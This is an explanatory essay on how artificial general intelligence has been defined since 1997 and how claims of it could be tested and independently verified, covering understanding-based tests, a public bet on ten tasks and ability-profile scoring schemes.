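# Defining artificial general intelligence by demonstrated understanding, and why verification matters

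## What AGI has meant since 1997, and what a definition must settle

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI system with roughly the range of abilities that people have. Nobody calls a chess program an AGI, even if it can beat every living player, because it can do nothing else. Researchers agree on this rough idea but disagree about how wide the range must be and how well the system must perform across it, and at least as much about what would count as evidence. When Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia suggested in September 2026 that AGI had arrived with the model GPT-6 Astra, neither named a definition, a test or a threshold, as the AGI Society pointed out in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026).

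### Two coinages

The earliest known use of the term is in a paper about war, *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), which Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, wrote for a conference on molecular nanotechnology. Gubrud worried that self-copying factories would make any arms race between equals unstable, since a rival who started building a day earlier could end up far ahead. Advanced AI could also create this danger, because it could run a whole war economy without workers or soldiers who tire or refuse.

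Gubrud therefore needed a name for systems that could replace people in such an economy. These systems "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", can "acquire, manipulate and reason with general knowledge", and are usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human intelligence. His examples include organising a mine, flying an aeroplane and planning a battle. Such a system need not copy the brain, and it need not be conscious or have any other competence its work does not require.

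This definition is demanding because it covers any industrial or military operation that needs human intelligence. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, quotes it without the words "industrial or military", which makes it look broader and less military than it was.

The people who made the term famous had not read Gubrud. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, proposed it independently in 2001, according to Burnell and colleagues, who include Legg. Ben Goertzel's *Who coined the term “AGI”?* gives the date as "2002 or so". Goertzel, an AI researcher for whom Legg had worked, was editing a book with Cassio Pennachin on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Its working title was "Real AI", which Goertzel knew would annoy people. He emailed friends to ask for a better title, and Legg suggested "artificial general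 intelligence". Goertzel did not much love the term but preferred it to the alternatives. "Strong AI", Ray Kurzweil's term, seemed to insult existing systems by implying they were weak, and philosophers already used it for a claim about whether a machine that behaves as if it had a mind really has one.

The book, *Artificial General Intelligence*, came out in late 2006. Goertzel and Pennachin presented it as naming a body of research that had no name. By AGI they meant, loosely, AI systems with "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control" that can solve varied complex problems in varied contexts, and can learn to solve problems that were unknown to them when they were built.

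A system could meet one of the two definitions without meeting the other. Gubrud defined AGI mainly by the roles it could fill. Goertzel and Pennachin defined it by traits of the system itself, namely some degree of self-understanding and self-control, and the ability to handle problems that nobody prepared it for. A system that runs mines and plans battles as well as any person, but has no grasp of itself and acts only on orders, would meet Gubrud's definition and fail Goertzel and Pennachin's. A self-directed machine that learns all sorts of new things at about the level of a bright ten-year-old would do the reverse.

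Neither definition is ready to apply. One requires a reasonable degree of self-understanding, but it doesn't specify how much is reasonable or what would be a sign of it. Gubrud's is closer to something one could check because it includes a list of jobs, though "essentially any" leaves plenty of room to argue about exceptions.

The lack of a definition hardly mattered for some years, because Legg had meant the term as the name of a field of study. Most AI work at the time aimed at a single skill, such as playing poker or turning text into speech, and Legg wanted a label for the older ambition of building a machine that could learn, reason, do mathematics and write poetry. In Google DeepMind's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), Legg recalled that people online later began to ask when AGI would arrive. They were using the term for a kind of artefact rather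 than a field of study, "and then it needs a definition". Legg conceded that not supplying one early on was perhaps a mistake.

### The choices inside a definition

Anyone who defines AGI makes at least six choices, often without announcing them.

A definition must settle which tasks count. Gubrud chose industrial and military ones. OpenAI's 2018 Charter specifies most economically valuable work, according to *AGI*, a survey of definitions by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. Legg now prefers the cognitive tasks that people can typically do. No definition can sensibly require every task because, as Goertzel concedes, every real system will be better at some kinds of problem than at others. Each definition therefore has to limit the range, and a system that narrowly misses one definition may easily meet another.

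How well a system must perform is a separate question from how many things it can do, though people often treat them as one. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, contrasts a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, with the first large language models (programs that learn to predict the next word of a text), which were general but barely articulate. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks generality is what counts and concludes that AGI arrived with those language models, as he and Peter Norvig argued in a 2023 essay. Others want human-level performance across the board, or something well above it. Goertzel told Musser that "the human level is an arbitrary point" and that machines will go beyond it. People who agree on every fact about what the systems can do can still date AGI's arrival years apart because they choose different levels.

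A definition that sets the bar at human level must say which humans it means. Legg argues for the typical person, because a lower bar would admit systems that fail at things we expect of almost anyone, while a much higher one would exclude many people whom we already credit with general intelligence. That seems right for what Legg calls "minimal AGI". Legg's "full AGI" is a much higher bar, since it would match the whole spectrum of human cognition, up to creating new theories in physics and great symphonies. Burnell and colleagues propose a more exact comparison group, a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. A system would look considerably worse against a panel of working professionals than against this sample.

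A definition must also settle whether AGI has to do physical work. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted machines that would read Shakespeare and also grease a car, according to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*. Gubrud included flying an aeroplane in the list of jobs, but wrote of replacing human brains and did not mention hands. For its own purposes, METR reserves the term for AI that can do nearly all non-physical work as well as an expert.

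A definition can also concern what a system is able to do or what happens once people deploy it. One of the definitions METR lists requires the world economy to grow by 10% a year. But growth depends on regulation and on how quickly firms adopt a technology, so a system could have every human ability without raising growth for some time. A financial test can also count a narrow system as AGI. When asked about a proposal to call a system AGI once it could turn a modest stake into a million dollars, Legg replied that a trading algorithm might manage that and be able to do nothing else.

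The remaining choice is whether to judge a model alone or the whole system it is part of. People seldom use a language model on its own; it comes with standing instructions, web search and other software tools. Burnell and colleagues would judge the whole system, partly because developers often do not disclose how the parts fit together and partly because the system is what people use. They admit it is awkward that the intelligence testers credit to a model then depends on the software around it, as though picking up a calculator made a person cleverer.

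Twenty years ago, people with quite different definitions of AGI could all say "not yet", because no system came near meeting any of them. Now that systems meet some definitions and miss others, the same people give different answers. They are like passengers on a long drive to the Bay Area who discover only near the end, where the roads to San Francisco and San Jose diverge, that they had different cities in mind. Legg has noticed something similar with forecasts. When one person expects AGI in three years and another in fifteen, he often finds on questioning them that they are predicting different things.

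*The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender, 2025) gives a less innocent explanation. It calls AGI "a vague signifier" and argues that its definitions mainly suit the economic arrangements of the people who claim to be building it. This has some merit, since even Goertzel was running a company that meant to commercialise AGI around the time of the book. But Gubrud was warning of an arms race, not raising capital, and his definition also conflicts with the others, so self-interest cannot fully explain the disagreement. The two explanations are compatible, because as systems get closer to AGI, somebody may gain more by announcing that a lesser achievement already counts. Under either explanation, it would help if people stated, before looking at the results, which observations would settle whether a system is AGI.

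### From a definition to a checked result

Suppose a company announces that its AI system can repair bicycles. A *definition* gives the meaning of the claim, here that the system can find and fix what is wrong with a bicycle. An *operational definition* specifies the observations that would show this, such as the system identifying the fault and the correct repair in nine out of ten cases across the common makes. A *test* is a procedure for collecting such observations, say 200 written fault reports with photographs and a marking scheme. *Verification* is a check, by someone other than the company or by a mechanical procedure, of whether this system really produced the answers and whether the examiners marked them correctly.

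These are easy to confuse. An auditor might establish beyond doubt that the system got 190 answers right, and a sceptic could accept that figure but still deny that the system can repair a bicycle, because it has never held a spanner. They disagree about the operational definition, which further auditing can't settle.

Legg defines AGI as an artificial agent that can do at least the cognitive things people can typically do. To test a system, he would assemble a large suite of tasks, perhaps thousands, with known human performance on each, and a single failure would disqualify the system. If it passed, a team that was allowed to look inside the system would spend a month or two searching for a cognitive task that people can typically do and it cannot. This proposal is more explicit than most, but it is not yet an actual test, because somebody would still have to write the tasks and somebody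 else would have to check the results. Burnell and colleagues want an independent third party to audit both.

The bicycle exam also illustrates the terms that testers use. The 200 reports and their marking scheme make up a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing systems. If the examiners keep the reports private, so that no developer can have trained a system on them, the exam is a *held-out test*. If the reports or their answers have leaked onto a cycling forum, and from there into the text that the system learned from, the exam suffers from *contamination*, and a high score may reflect memory more than skill. Burnell and colleagues observe that many of the best existing benchmarks are fully public, which leaves them open to contamination.

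*Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is named after. A written exam on bicycle faults might measure familiarity with repair manuals rather than skill at diagnosing faults. Even tests with a long history can have this problem. In 2003 Sanghi and Dowe described an undergraduate project, a program of about 960 lines, that scored above the human average of 100 on some IQ tests. It recognised a few common question formats and could do nothing else. IQ tests are informative about people because people who do well on such questions tend to have other abilities too, but that correlation need not hold for a machine.

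The *harness* is the software around a model during a test, which controls what the model sees, remembers and can do. One harness might let the system enlarge the photographs and keep notes from case to case. Another might let it search the web, and then the exam would no longer measure what the system itself knows about bicycles. The effect on scores can be large. The AGI Society reports that on one benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with a standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between requests.

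A *human baseline* is the measured performance of a described group of people on the same tasks under the same conditions. Professional mechanics and passers-by would set very different baselines for the bicycle exam, and if the system may consult a manual, the people should be allowed to as well. Burnell and colleagues also recommend that testers report how uncertain each score is, because such a system can behave very differently on two attempts at the same task.

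### Four positions

People who accept this vocabulary can still disagree about what AGI is, and four definitions have serious defenders. The most demanding requires a system to show understanding by performing, under independent checks, the range of mental and physical tasks that people do. Researchers who start from psychology define AGI by a profile of human cognitive abilities, in which a severe weakness in one area counts against a system however well it performs in the others. Others define it by how efficiently a system learns new skills rather than by the skills it already has, because, they argue, enough training can produce almost any particular skill. Under the economic definition, AGI is a system that can do most of the work people are paid for, regardless of how it works internally.

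## The case for defining AGI by understanding shown in checked action

No single text sets out the most demanding of the four definitions in full, so readers have to assemble it from several sources. *Physical AI* (2026) comes closest with "physical AGI". By its definition, such a system can understand, learn and reason about many subjects, act dependably on real objects, and handle new problems in many fields about as well as capable people do. This includes most of the same requirements but does not specify who decides whether a system meets them.

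*Evaluating Understanding* (Bieger and Thórisson, 2017) gives a good reason to care about understanding even if what we want is a system that does things. Nobody can test a system in every situation it will meet, especially those its builders never foresaw. A system that has memorised what works will do well as long as nothing relevant changes. But if it doesn't grasp why its methods worked, it has no systematic way to adapt them, and it may break down or have to start learning from scratch. Understanding would therefore give us a reason to expect success on untested tasks. A definition of *general* intelligence needs such a reason, because any test covers only a small part of the range of tasks.

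### Four signs of understanding a bicycle pump

Bieger and Thórisson define understanding something as having an accurate model of its parts, how they affect one another, and how the whole affects other things. Since the model is inside the system, testers can only look for signs of it. They propose four: predicting what the thing will do, achieving goals with it, explaining it, and creating or re-creating it.

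The running example is an electronic circuit that adds binary digits, but a bicycle pump works too. In a simple hand pump, a piston slides inside a tube. Pushing the handle squeezes the air until its pressure exceeds the tyre's, and then the tyre valve opens and the air goes in. Pulling the handle back lets the valve shut and draws fresh air in past a flexible washer on the piston.

A tester could ask how far a pump's handle must travel before any air enters a tyre that already holds air at four times the outside pressure. If the temperature stayed the same, halving the volume would double the pressure, so the answer is about three-quarters of the way down. (Compression warms the air, so in practice it happens somewhat sooner.) Testers can also ask for a *prediction* from effect to cause, such as what is wrong if the handle goes down without resistance and the tyre stays flat. A split washer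 would explain it, but so would a loose hose, so even someone who understands pumps perfectly could guess wrong. Bieger and Thórisson therefore recommend questions where the information supplied leaves only one right answer. They consider prediction the least thorough test to use alone, because correlations are often enough for it. A system that had seen thousands of records of people pumping could predict a firmer tyre without understanding why pumping makes it firmer.

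To test *goal achievement*, the examiner sets a starting state, a goal, controls and perhaps some forbidden outcomes. The system might have to bring a soft tyre up to full pressure within fifty strokes, without overshooting, using a pump whose washer has dried out. It has to reason backwards from the goal. The pressure will rise only if the washer seals, and the washer will seal only if somebody greases it first. A system that couldn't write out this plan might still show by its actions that it had one. To make sure that such a task is possible, Bieger and Thórisson have the examiner act at random from the starting state and use one of the resulting states as the goal. Choosing a rarer state makes the task harder.

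A good *explanation* picks out the cause that matters and leaves out the rest. If the pump worked yesterday and its washer split overnight, the split washer explains why it doesn't work today, even though the pump also needs a hose and air. Examiners can then ask why a split washer matters, or why squeezed air pushes back. A system relying on memorised sentences will tend to run out of answers sooner than one with a real model. Examiners can also look for a model's limits by changing the circumstances. Bieger and Thórisson suggest asking a tennis player about tennis in microgravity. With the pump, one could ask about filling a tyre at 5,500 metres, where air pressure is about half that at sea level. Each stroke takes in about half as much air, so reaching the same gauge reading takes about twice as many strokes.

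On *re-creation*, Bieger and Thórisson quote the physicist Richard Feynman's line "What I cannot create, I do not understand." To test it, the examiner might hand over a large syringe, some tubing and a burst balloon, and ask for something that inflates an inner tube. Anyone who thinks of a pump as a metal tube with a handle will be stuck. A pump needs a space that can shrink, with one valve that only lets air in and another that only lets it out.

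They concede that a system might pass some of these tests without understanding, but think it unlikely to pass all four. That seems plausible, because each test would need a different shortcut. Correlations that help with prediction are not much use to someone working with a syringe and a burst balloon. But the paper reports no experiments, and part of it is out of date. In 2017 almost no AI system could explain anything, so a good explanation would have been impressive. Language models have since learned from vast amounts of human explanation, and a fluent account of how a pump works is now one of the easiest things to get from them.

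Explanations can still be valuable, because a good explanation of one answer implies the ability to answer many similar questions, so the examiner can ask fewer of them. Leyton-Brown and Shoham (2024) make this precise in *Understanding Understanding*. For example, a pupil who correctly describes how to carry digits has in effect answered many sums, provided the pupil actually uses that method. With a language model it would be wise to check this, for example by seeing whether a system that attributes a fault to the washer then replaces the washer.

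### What a task list leaves out

Seth Herd's GPT-4-era essay *Sapience, understanding, and “AGI”* argues that understanding is mainly an activity. Someone who has just heard about the platypus might imagine one swimming, wonder how big it is, and notice that a furry animal laying eggs sounds wrong. If the picture doesn't fit with everything else they know, they ask questions or revise it. Herd describes this as actively testing and improving one's concepts, which works on almost any subject, including one's own thinking.

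Two systems that can do the same 500 tasks would score equally on a test of those tasks, even if one can do nothing else and the other can notice that it doesn't understand task 501 and work out how to do it. In Herd's view, only the second is fully general, since "it can teach itself to do anything". Herd thinks "AGI" originally implied both this capacity and the pursuit of goals, but lost those meanings as more people used the term. The essay proposes a new word, "sapience", instead of trying to restore the original meaning of "AGI".

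Herd argues largely from introspection and admits that language models use concepts remarkably well without active self-testing. Such testing may therefore be only one of several routes to understanding, and it would be rash to make it a condition of AGI. Herd's argument still supports including some test tasks that the system has to learn during the test. Bieger and Thórisson reach a similar view by a different argument. They think that a general system's ability to acquire understanding probably matters more than what it already understands, and they would measure that ability by testing the system before and after it has had a chance to learn.

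Herd guessed that GPT-5 or GPT-6 might be capable enough to test and improve its own understanding, given suitable software around it. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra wrote its own compact symbolic models of unfamiliar puzzle worlds while working out how to solve them. Gary Marcus, a well-known sceptic about such systems, welcomed this in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), but he thought the key question was how robust the ability is.

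### A robot student and a bet

Ben Goertzel proposed in 2012 that a robot would count as an AGI once it could enrol at a human university, take classes as people do, and get its degree. *What is AGI?* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, ranks this test as probably harder than passing for human in conversation or making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, but easier than doing economically important jobs.

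The test has several strengths. A degree takes years and involves many teachers, who set new questions each time and have no stake in the robot. The robot also has to learn the material rather than arrive knowing it. Goertzel (2014), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, thought that a graduating robot might be a fairly straightforward sign of human-level AGI, but that measures of partial progress were more contentious. It is hard to say what a robot has shown if it passes its first year and fails its second. Another problem is that university examiners check only a little of what their students can do, because they can take the rest for granted in a person. The same problem let a 960-line program do well on IQ tests. The test's physical demands also depend on the subject, since a philosophy degree would require much less manual skill than a dentistry degree.

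According to Axios' *This robot went to college*, a robot called Bina48 passed a 16-week course on the philosophy of love at Notre Dame de Namur University in California, alongside 31 classmates, with a grade of "superior quality". But William Barry, who taught the course, had also worked with Bina48's developers to prepare it for college, and described the aim as improving its ability to communicate and build rapport with the other students. The grade would be better evidence if it had come from someone with no part in the project, and one course is much less than a degree.

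Marcus and Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, dealt with the question of who judges more carefully. In December 2024 Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, bet on whether AI systems would be able to do at least eight of ten tasks by that date:

1. Watch a new mainstream film, follow its twists, know when to laugh, summarise it without spoilers or inventions, and answer questions about the characters and their motives.
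2. Read new mainstream novels and reliably answer questions of the same kind, including ones that go beyond the literal text.
3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries, up to the standard of the New York Times, without obvious fabrications.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in its world.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing any cases.
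6. Reliably produce more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description or by working with a non-expert, without just gluing existing libraries together.
7. Write Pulitzer-calibre books, both fiction and non-fiction, with little or no human help.
8. Write Oscar-calibre screenplays on the same terms.
9. Make paradigm-shifting scientific discoveries of Nobel calibre, also on the same terms.
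10. Translate arbitrary mathematical proofs from ordinary mathematical prose into a form that a computer can check.

Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity if AI manages eight of the tasks, and Brundage gives $20,000 if it doesn't. They agreed that eight would be strong evidence for the "general" in AGI. A panel acceptable to both decides whether AI has succeeded, and it can consult anyone and take months. Using ten entirely separate systems isn't allowed, but some tailoring to each task is, at a modest cost such as a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of work. They later clarified the mathematical task and made it easier. Succeeding on 20 out of 20 papers from different areas would be enough, and the proofs need only build on mathematics already in formal libraries or within easy reach of them. They left out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, partly because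 progress in hardware is hard to predict.

Marcus and Brundage expect an ordinary adult to manage four of the tasks and an expert two more. The other four are at the limits of what the most proficient people can do. A system that completed only the ordinary-adult and expert tasks would score six. To reach eight, it would also need two feats such as a Pulitzer-calibre book and a Nobel-calibre discovery, which almost nobody alive could do. Eight successes would be strong evidence of generality, but a lower score would be weak evidence against it, and the threshold would be a poor definition of human-level intelligence.

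On 3 September 2026 Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had yet succeeded at any of the ten. Marcus is a party to the bet, and the panel may disagree. Within days, AGI Society reported, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. An internal model had found the proof, and GPT-6 Astra put it into checkable form. This is relevant to scientific discovery and the translation of proofs, though a single proof does not meet the standard of 20 out of 20.

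### The definition in four parts

Together, these sources give roughly this definition. To count as an AGI, a system must succeed about as reliably as competent people on new mental and physical tasks from across the range that people handle, including predicting, explaining and building. Someone independent of its developer must also have checked that it does.

The *task range* excludes a chess program, however strong, and a system that can discuss pumps but not use one. A single system also has to cover the range. In discussing the Navier–Stokes proof, AGI Society points out that a company that shows one ability in one model and another ability in a second hasn't shown that either model has both.

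*Novelty* excludes success from memory, so the robot student should not be given last year's exam papers, and the pump builder should not be asked to copy a pump from a manual. It also excludes a system whose engineers rebuild it for each task, because the engineers are then doing the adapting. *Physical AI* likewise requires a system to gain further competence without being redesigned for each task. The bet is more lenient, but its cost limits serve the same purpose.

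Requiring a *success rate* rules out lucky demonstrations, such as a robot folding one shirt on camera after forty failures. But a good average can still hide disastrous failures. Leyton-Brown and Shoham require a system that answers questions on a subject to reach a passing average score, say 0.7 out of 1. The probability of a ridiculous answer, meaning one that scores zero, must also be tiny, say below 0.001. They don't require it to be exactly zero, because we credit people with understanding despite occasional lapses. "I don't know" can be a good answer. The same applies to actions. A robot mechanic that repairs nine bicycles has done well if it reports that it can't repair the tenth, but not if it removes the tenth's brakes instead.

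The *independent check* excludes announcements, including those that Greg Brockman and Jensen Huang made in September 2026. It is the oddest part of the definition because it isn't about the system itself. It makes more sense to read the range, novelty and success rate as conditions for being an AGI, and the check as a condition for calling something one. Otherwise, a system with every ability on the list would become an AGI only when the auditors signed their report, even though the system hadn't changed, which can't be right. Similarly, many people can drive safely before they pass their driving test, but we are right to require the test rather than take their word for it.

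### Objections

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and colleagues (2026) argue against defining AGI by the range of tasks people can do. They say that people are specialists who can't see their own blind spots, so such a definition doesn't describe generality. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, who they say seems superb at chess only because other people are so bad at it, while ordinary computers beat him easily. They add that definitions based on doing tasks are hard to assess because testers would face an ever-growing, ill-defined set of benchmarks, whereas definitions based on learning tasks have an obvious measure, the speed of adaptation.

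Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a human brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people have limited time, memory and attention, and so can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They seem to be right, but a definition can refer to the things people do without assuming that people can do everything. The word "general" may then be slightly misleading, and Goldfeder and colleagues think the choice of word matters a great deal when it names the goal of a whole field. That is a reason to rename the goal, but it gives us no reason to doubt that a system could meet it.

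The complaint about assessment is more serious. Examiners needn't test everything, since a random sample can support a confident estimate, but nobody has a complete list of what people do from which to draw that sample. Shane Legg's proposed search for failures, also described on the Dwarkesh Podcast, helps because it doesn't require a list. How much examiners find will still depend on how long they look and what they think to try. A defender can at most publish the range of tasks in advance and accept that another examiner might have chosen a different range. Measuring adaptation has the same problem, because somebody must choose what the system has to adapt to. Goldfeder and colleagues instead propose a system that can learn to exceed humans at anything *important* that humans can do, but "important" is no more precise than "the tasks people do".

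Another worry is that no human would pass. MIRI's post discusses a version of the employment test with a separate vocational exam for each important job, and calls it a bit "unfair" because probably no single person could pass a long list of these exams. The post replies that many unusually skilled people could pass nearly all of them if they had a whole lifetime to train for each, and that an AGI could train much more quickly because of its faster thinking and near-perfect memory. But this defends a test of something well above any actual person. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets a more sensible bar for human level, which is the abilities that well-educated individuals frequently have rather than the combined knowledge and skills of all of them.

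In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) use several kinds of evidence instead of a single decisive test. According to Erika Johnson of UC San Diego, they weigh increasingly demanding tiers, as we do with people. The first is adequate conversation, the second is expert performance such as olympiad gold medals and doctoral-level problem solving, and the third is revolutionary discovery, which few humans ever achieve. They conclude that the leading language models already meet the first two tiers. Someone who defines AGI by checked action across a range of tasks can use part of this approach without accepting that conclusion. The definition could require the everyday tasks that nearly all adults manage, plus a sample of skilled trades and professions that the system may train for first, as an apprentice would. Nobody would then have to be a surgeon,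 a plumber and a translator at once. Because it allows training, the definition would partly measure learning, which brings it closer to the rival definition based on skill acquisition.

A purely behavioural test might reward mimicry, where a system produces the right actions for the wrong reasons. Teachers have worried about this for much longer than AI researchers have. Leyton-Brown and Shoham quote a 1956 education text by Benjamin Bloom and colleagues: "Doing something correctly, therefore, is not, by itself, evidence of understanding." But Bloom's remedy was largely to test more demanding behaviour. Students should solve problems that they can't solve by remembering a similar one from class, and be able to explain why their answer is right. Testing machines on novel tasks and for the four signs of understanding applies the same remedy.

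Philosophers have deeper arguments that no behaviour could ever be enough to show understanding, and the sources of the definition respond to them differently. Leyton-Brown and Shoham follow the pragmatist Charles Peirce, who held that our idea of a thing is just our idea of its practical effects. They would accept that a system understands if all its behaviour fits that claim, so they would count a mimic that never slipped up as understanding. Bieger and Thórisson can't agree, because they take understanding to be the model inside the system, and tests can only provide evidence of it. On their view, a perfect mimic would be a false positive, which more varied tests make less likely but can't rule out.

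## AGI as a match for human cognitive abilities

Psychologists can't look inside a mind to see what it understands, so for more than a century they have given people many short tests and worked out from the scores which abilities people have. On one view of AGI, which borrows their results, a system is an AGI if it matches people on each of these abilities, measured separately. Much of this view's appeal is that psychologists drew up the list of abilities for another purpose, before anyone had an AI system to promote.

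In 2023, Google DeepMind proposed "Levels of AGI", a framework that treats general intelligence as a matter of degree and defines stages on the way to AGI. A system's stage depends on how much it can do and how well it does it, measured against percentiles of human performance. Placing a system on this scale still required a list of abilities and a way to measure each one.

### Ten abilities, ten points each

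*A Definition of AGI*, which Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety published with 32 co-authors in October 2025, counts a system as an AGI if it matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in both the range of its cognitive abilities and its skill at each. The co-authors include Gary Marcus and Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who helped develop the theory of human abilities behind the definition.

The theory is called Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) theory, after three psychologists. Its main evidence comes from factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. If people who are good at one memory test are usually good at other memory tests, but not especially good at telling sounds apart, then the memory tests probably draw on a shared ability. CHC arranges abilities in three layers, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities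 such as reasoning and visual processing in the middle, and narrow abilities such as working out a rule from examples at the bottom. There are more than 80 narrow abilities, according to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026). By the 2000s, nearly all the major intelligence tests that clinicians give to individuals had moved towards this scheme, whether or not their publishers said so.

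Hendrycks and colleagues adapt ten abilities from the middle layer, leaving out motor skills and touch because they want to measure the mind and not its limbs or sensors. Each ability is worth 10 points, and only a total of 100 counts as AGI. They scored two OpenAI models:

| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
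| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

Long-term memory storage is the ability to learn something new and remember it later. A tester might show the system a film and ask about its main conflict the following weekend, or mention an address in the morning and ask for it in the evening. Neither model scored any points. Retrieval concerns what a system already knows, and four of its ten points are for not making things up. One question is about the strategy that won Napoleon his South African campaign, which never took place. Both models earned four points for fluency, such as listing many uses for a pencil, and none for avoiding fabrication.

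The scores are uneven within abilities as well as between them. GPT-5 got all four points for transcribing speech, but none for hearing whether two made-up words rhyme or for repeating a rhythm. Hendrycks and colleagues call such a profile "jagged". They think it arises because models do well wherever huge amounts of training data help, but lack some basic machinery that people have.

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI with task descriptions and examples rather than a fixed exam, and they invite anyone to grade a system by hand using the best tests available at the time. They usually treat success on a particular dataset as necessary but not sufficient. This approach makes it harder for a developer to train for the test, but it falls well short of an independent check, because two graders may reach different totals and readers must judge whether a grader was reasonable.

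The scores are also old. In August 2026, the project page for *A Definition of AGI* still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the 57% score measures OpenAI's progress by 2025, not the performance of today's systems.

### What the average hides

GPT-5's total is an ordinary average of its ten scores. With the scores written as fractions, it is (0.9 + 1 + 1 + 0.7 + 0.4 + 0 + 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.6 + 0.3) / 10 = 0.57. In this average, full marks in mathematics make up for having no long-term memory storage. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90% and still have a kind of amnesia that severely limits what it can do, and they recommend publishing the whole profile alongside the total.

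Low scores reduce a geometric mean more than an arithmetic mean. The geometric mean here is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, so a single zero makes it zero. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both have a geometric mean of zero, so this measure shows no progress between two models of very different ability. Without memory storage, GPT-5's other nine scores have an arithmetic mean of 63% and a geometric mean of 58%, so its zero in memory storage accounts for nearly all of the gap between its two means.

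Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, looks for something between these extremes. Fourati argues that general intelligence requires adequate competence in every essential ability, because abilities depend on one another. Reasoning needs working memory, for example, and learning needs somewhere to keep what one has learned. The proposed measure uses a family of generalised means, in which an exponent p controls how far strengths can make up for weaknesses:

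M(p) = [(s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10]^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the ten scores. When p is 1, this is the ordinary average. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and at −1 it is the harmonic mean, which penalizes low scores even more. If there were only two abilities and a system scored 0.9 on one and 0.1 on the other, its mean would be 0.5 when p is 1, 0.3 when p is 0, and 0.18 when p is −1. Fourati averages M(p) over the whole range from −1 to 1 by finding the area under the curve and dividing by two. A system with equal scores on all ten abilities gets the same result as before, but GPT-5 drops to 24% and GPT-4 to 7%.

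The formula breaks down when p is negative and a score is zero, so Fourati replaces any score below one in a million with one in a million. This is why the published results give GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%, even though the true value is zero. The 16% doesn't mean much, because it depends on the floor. A floor of one in a billion would give about 8%, a floor of one in a thousand would give about 31%, and no realistic test could tell us which floor is right.

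The averaged measure is less sensitive to zeros because most of it comes from positive values of p, where a zero score lowers the mean less. Fourati used an earlier version of the scores, which added up to 58%. The current scores give about 23% with the same floor, and 22% with no floor if we count the mean as zero whenever p is zero or negative. A floor of one in a thousand would raise the result to roughly 28%. "About a quarter" is therefore a fair summary, but differences of a few percentage points are not meaningful.

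As evidence for the measure, Fourati notes that 24% is much closer than 58% to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract puzzles on which two versions of the model scored about 10% and 18%. This evidence is weak because percentages on different tests are not directly comparable, and a comparison with a mathematics exam would have favoured 58%.

A more serious problem for any strict measure is that it depends on how one divides the abilities. McGrew's table of 16 broad abilities, which *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* reproduces, treats long-term storage and retrieval as a single ability. If we merge storage and retrieval in the same way, GPT-5 gets 2 out of 10 for long-term memory. Its arithmetic mean rises slightly to 61%, but its geometric mean jumps from zero to 54%, although nothing about GPT-5 has changed. It is reasonable to separate the two,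 since someone can remember old facts well and still fail to take in new ones, but it is uncomfortable for the score to depend so much on that choice.

Finer divisions have the opposite effect. GPT-5's score for on-the-spot reasoning falls from 70% to 19% when Fourati applies a weighted geometric mean within that category, because the model scored zero on adapting to unstated rules. With fine enough divisions, nearly everyone has a zero somewhere. A deaf person would fail the speech tests, but that would not show a lack of general intelligence.

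None of this affects whether a system is an AGI under the definition, because the total is 100 only if every ability gets full marks, and then every kind of mean is also 100. Fourati worries that a system could look general while failing completely at memory. Such a system would not count as an AGI, but the concern is a good reason not to read 57% as "more than halfway there".

Hendrycks and colleagues weighted the ten abilities equally to emphasise breadth, and they concede that other weights could be reasonable. If memory storage were worth 20 points and the other nine abilities shared the remaining 80 equally, GPT-5 would score 51%. Some of the smaller weights within these abilities are hard to defend. For example, planning is worth one point out of 100, the same as judging simple musical patterns.

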